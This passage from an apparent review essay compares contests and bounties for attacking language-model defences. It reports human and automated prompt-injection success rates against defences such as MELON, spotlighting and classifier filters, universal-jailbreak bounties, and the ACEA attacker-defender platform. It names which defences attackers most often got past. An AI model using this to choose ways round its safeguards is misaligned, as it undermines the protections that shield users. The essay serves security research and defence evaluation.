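A smaller contest in September 2025 shows differences in skill more clearly. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses this ten-day event, run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box, which had 11 tasks against defences that the organisers had built. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task. Among those 217, about 98% solved the easiest task and 34% solved the last, which had several layers of protection.

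These percentages leave out everyone who tried and solved nothing. For the last task, the records also include everyone who started it. Of those 170 people, 74 (44%) succeeded, and 73 of the 74 solved at least ten of the 11 tasks overall. Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that skilled players still struggle against layered defences. That is true of most individuals, but a defence that 74 people can break in ten days would soon have been beaten under the 2018 rules.

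### Five hundred people against five defences

Most of these contests compare models and don't measure how much a particular defence adds. Nasr and colleagues designed their human contest to measure this. They took tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel jobs for agents, each paired with a harmful action that an attacker wants. For each of five published defences, they chose one pair and ran it with and without the defence. More than 500 people took part, and the contest used ten models.

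The organisers hid each model's identity behind a false name and did not tell participants that some models had a defence. A program judged whether the agent had carried out both the harmful action and the user's own request. It sometimes made mistakes, and people ruled on appeals. In the main results, Nasr and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent carried out the harmful action, even if it did not complete the user's request, to match the rule for their automated attacks.

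Each task had a $200 prize for the shortest prompt that worked, and anyone who found a shorter one could take the prize from its current holder. A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The seven people with the highest totals shared another $14,600, of which $8,000 went to the winner. These rules kept participants working on a defence that somebody had already broken, whereas the 2018 draft would have given them no reason to continue after the week of the first break. However, the rules rewarded brevity, and several short prompts may all depend on the same weakness.

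Twenty-nine combinations of a defence and a model were attacked both by people in the contest and by an automated search, which tried up to 800 texts on each. A standard attack text, fixed in advance, had worked on none of them. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations, and at least one contestant succeeded on every one.

The comparison favours the humans because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have done considerably better. But a defender faces every attacker, so the humans' combined success rate is the relevant figure for security.

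Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in the trials of all five defences, which gives the clearest picture of what each defence achieved:

| Defence | What it does | Successful submissions without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 4.4% | 3.0% |
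| Protect AI | Flags suspicious text with a classifier | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| PromptGuard | Does the same with a different classifier | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the agent should trust | 28.8% | 43.7% |

The rates can be compared only within each row, because each defence protected a different task. Three of the five rates were higher with the defence than without. This doesn't prove that the defences did harm, because participants chose what to attack and how often, and those who had solved the undefended version may have used what they learned on the defended one. MELON reduced the rate most, but participants still recorded 69 successful attacks on it.

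The published rate is 0.0% for three combinations of a defence and a model. Either the successes were too rare to show after rounding, or these combinations were not among the 29.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in use, but they did not do this in their own contest. Participants who knew the defences would probably have needed fewer attempts, so the results set a lower limit on what attackers can do.

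Some of the defences also made the agents much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, 58% with MELON and 39% with the Protect AI detector. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching made almost no difference. The detector cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half, and attackers still got past it. By comparison, a bird-or-bicycle model may abstain on less than half that share of clean pictures.

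### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It is the closest equivalent in language models to a mistake that an attacker can repeat. Some companies pay outsiders to find one, as Anthropic did for the safeguards it calls Constitutional Classifiers. In such a bounty, the company supplies the only defence and pays outsiders only for breaking it.

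Other bounties deal with prompt injection. Reflection and several other developers sponsor a three-week bounty on Gray Swan's site, where participants attack the software that companies use to run their agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Attacking real products avoids one weakness of contests that use simulated tools, which is that their results may not carry over to the systems people use.

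### Connecting any attacker to any defender

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) offers a platform on which anyone can match an attacking program against a defending one. It is not a public contest and has no prizes. Both programs connect over the internet through a simple protocol, and their owners don't have to reveal code or weights. A company that could not have entered the 2018 contest because its model is secret could use this platform.

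In each round the attacker writes a message to a target, a language model with planted secrets. The defender can block the message, rewrite it, or edit the target's reply. The attacker declares a goal in advance. If the goal comes with a marker that a program can recognise, the program determines who won. Otherwise, a language model judges the round.

The platform also separates the defender's effect from the target's own resistance, which most contests combine. When a defender blocks a message, the target still answers it in private, so the judge can see whether the attack would have worked. The platform also records whether the defender or the target stopped each attack. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately weak defence had a perfect record even though it blocked nothing, because the target itself refused all 30 attacks.

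Shen and colleagues then tried four defences on up to four targets. The weakest defence let through none of the attacks on one target and 70% of those on another. A defence's score means little unless one knows which model it protected, and this is true of the other contests too. The unbroken combination in LLMail-Inject, for example, succeeded partly because of GPT-4o-mini, which gave attackers more trouble than the other model throughout the first phase.

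The trials were small, and their results varied when repeated. Three runs with the same attacker, defence and target had success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, an average of 13.3%. If each attempt had an independent 13.3% chance of success, a run of 30 attempts would have no successes only about once in 70 runs. The attempts were probably not independent, because the attacker received hints based on earlier rounds and could settle on a good or bad approach. Shen and colleagues also did not record which language models were the targets and had to reconstruct this from other logs.

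### Who may defend, and who gets paid?

The table sets the 2018 proposal beside the later designs.

| Contest | Who may enter a defence | What the attacker sees | What counts as a break | Who judges | Can defenders win money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 proposal | Anyone | Code and weights | One confident mistake on a clear image | At least three people, unanimously | Yes, after 90 unbroken days |
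| ImageNet, 2021 | Organisers only | Scores for submitted pictures in the first two rounds | A wrong label on an altered picture that keeps its meaning | Five people, by majority | No |
| SaTML, 2024 | Any team | Replies from the defended model | The correct secret | A program | Yes, the top three |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | Organisers only | How the defences work and which steps an email completed | An undetected email that causes the right action | A program | No |
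| Gray Swan agents, 2025 | Organisers only | Replies from unnamed agents | A broken rule | An AI system, with appeals to people | No |
| Gray Swan injections, from 2025 | Organisers only | The conversation, the action to cause and the agent's response | A harmful action that the reply conceals | Usually a program and a language model | No |
| Nasr and colleagues' contest, 2025 | Organisers only | Limited feedback, without the names of models or defences | The harmful action and the user's task | A program, with appeals to people | No |
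| ACEA, 2026 | Anyone who connects one | Depends on the attacking program | The attacker's declared goal | A program or a language model | No prizes |

Among the later contests, only SaTML paid people to defend. In the others, researchers could not enter their own defences, let alone stake money on them as the 2018 draft allows. Developers have other reasons to take part. Several supplied unreleased models for the Gray Swan contests, and after the injection contest each laboratory received the successful attacks on its own models, which it can use to improve them. These benefits don't extend to a student who has a new method but no model to protect.

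Organisers have practical reasons for accepting only attacks. A prompt takes minutes to write, and a program can score it in seconds. To evaluate a defence, organisers must check that the defended model is still useful, provide computing time and recruit enough attackers to show whether the defence holds up. SaTML reduced this work by limiting defenders to instructions and filters around two existing models. Defenders therefore could not train more robust models, which the 2018 contest was meant to encourage.

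The rules of the language-model contests did not give attackers the weights of any defended model, although some of the models were public. Attackers still broke nearly everything, and full access would have made their work easier. The only combination that survived a whole phase, in LLMail-Inject, has not yet been tested against an attacker with full access, the kind Brown and colleagues had in mind.
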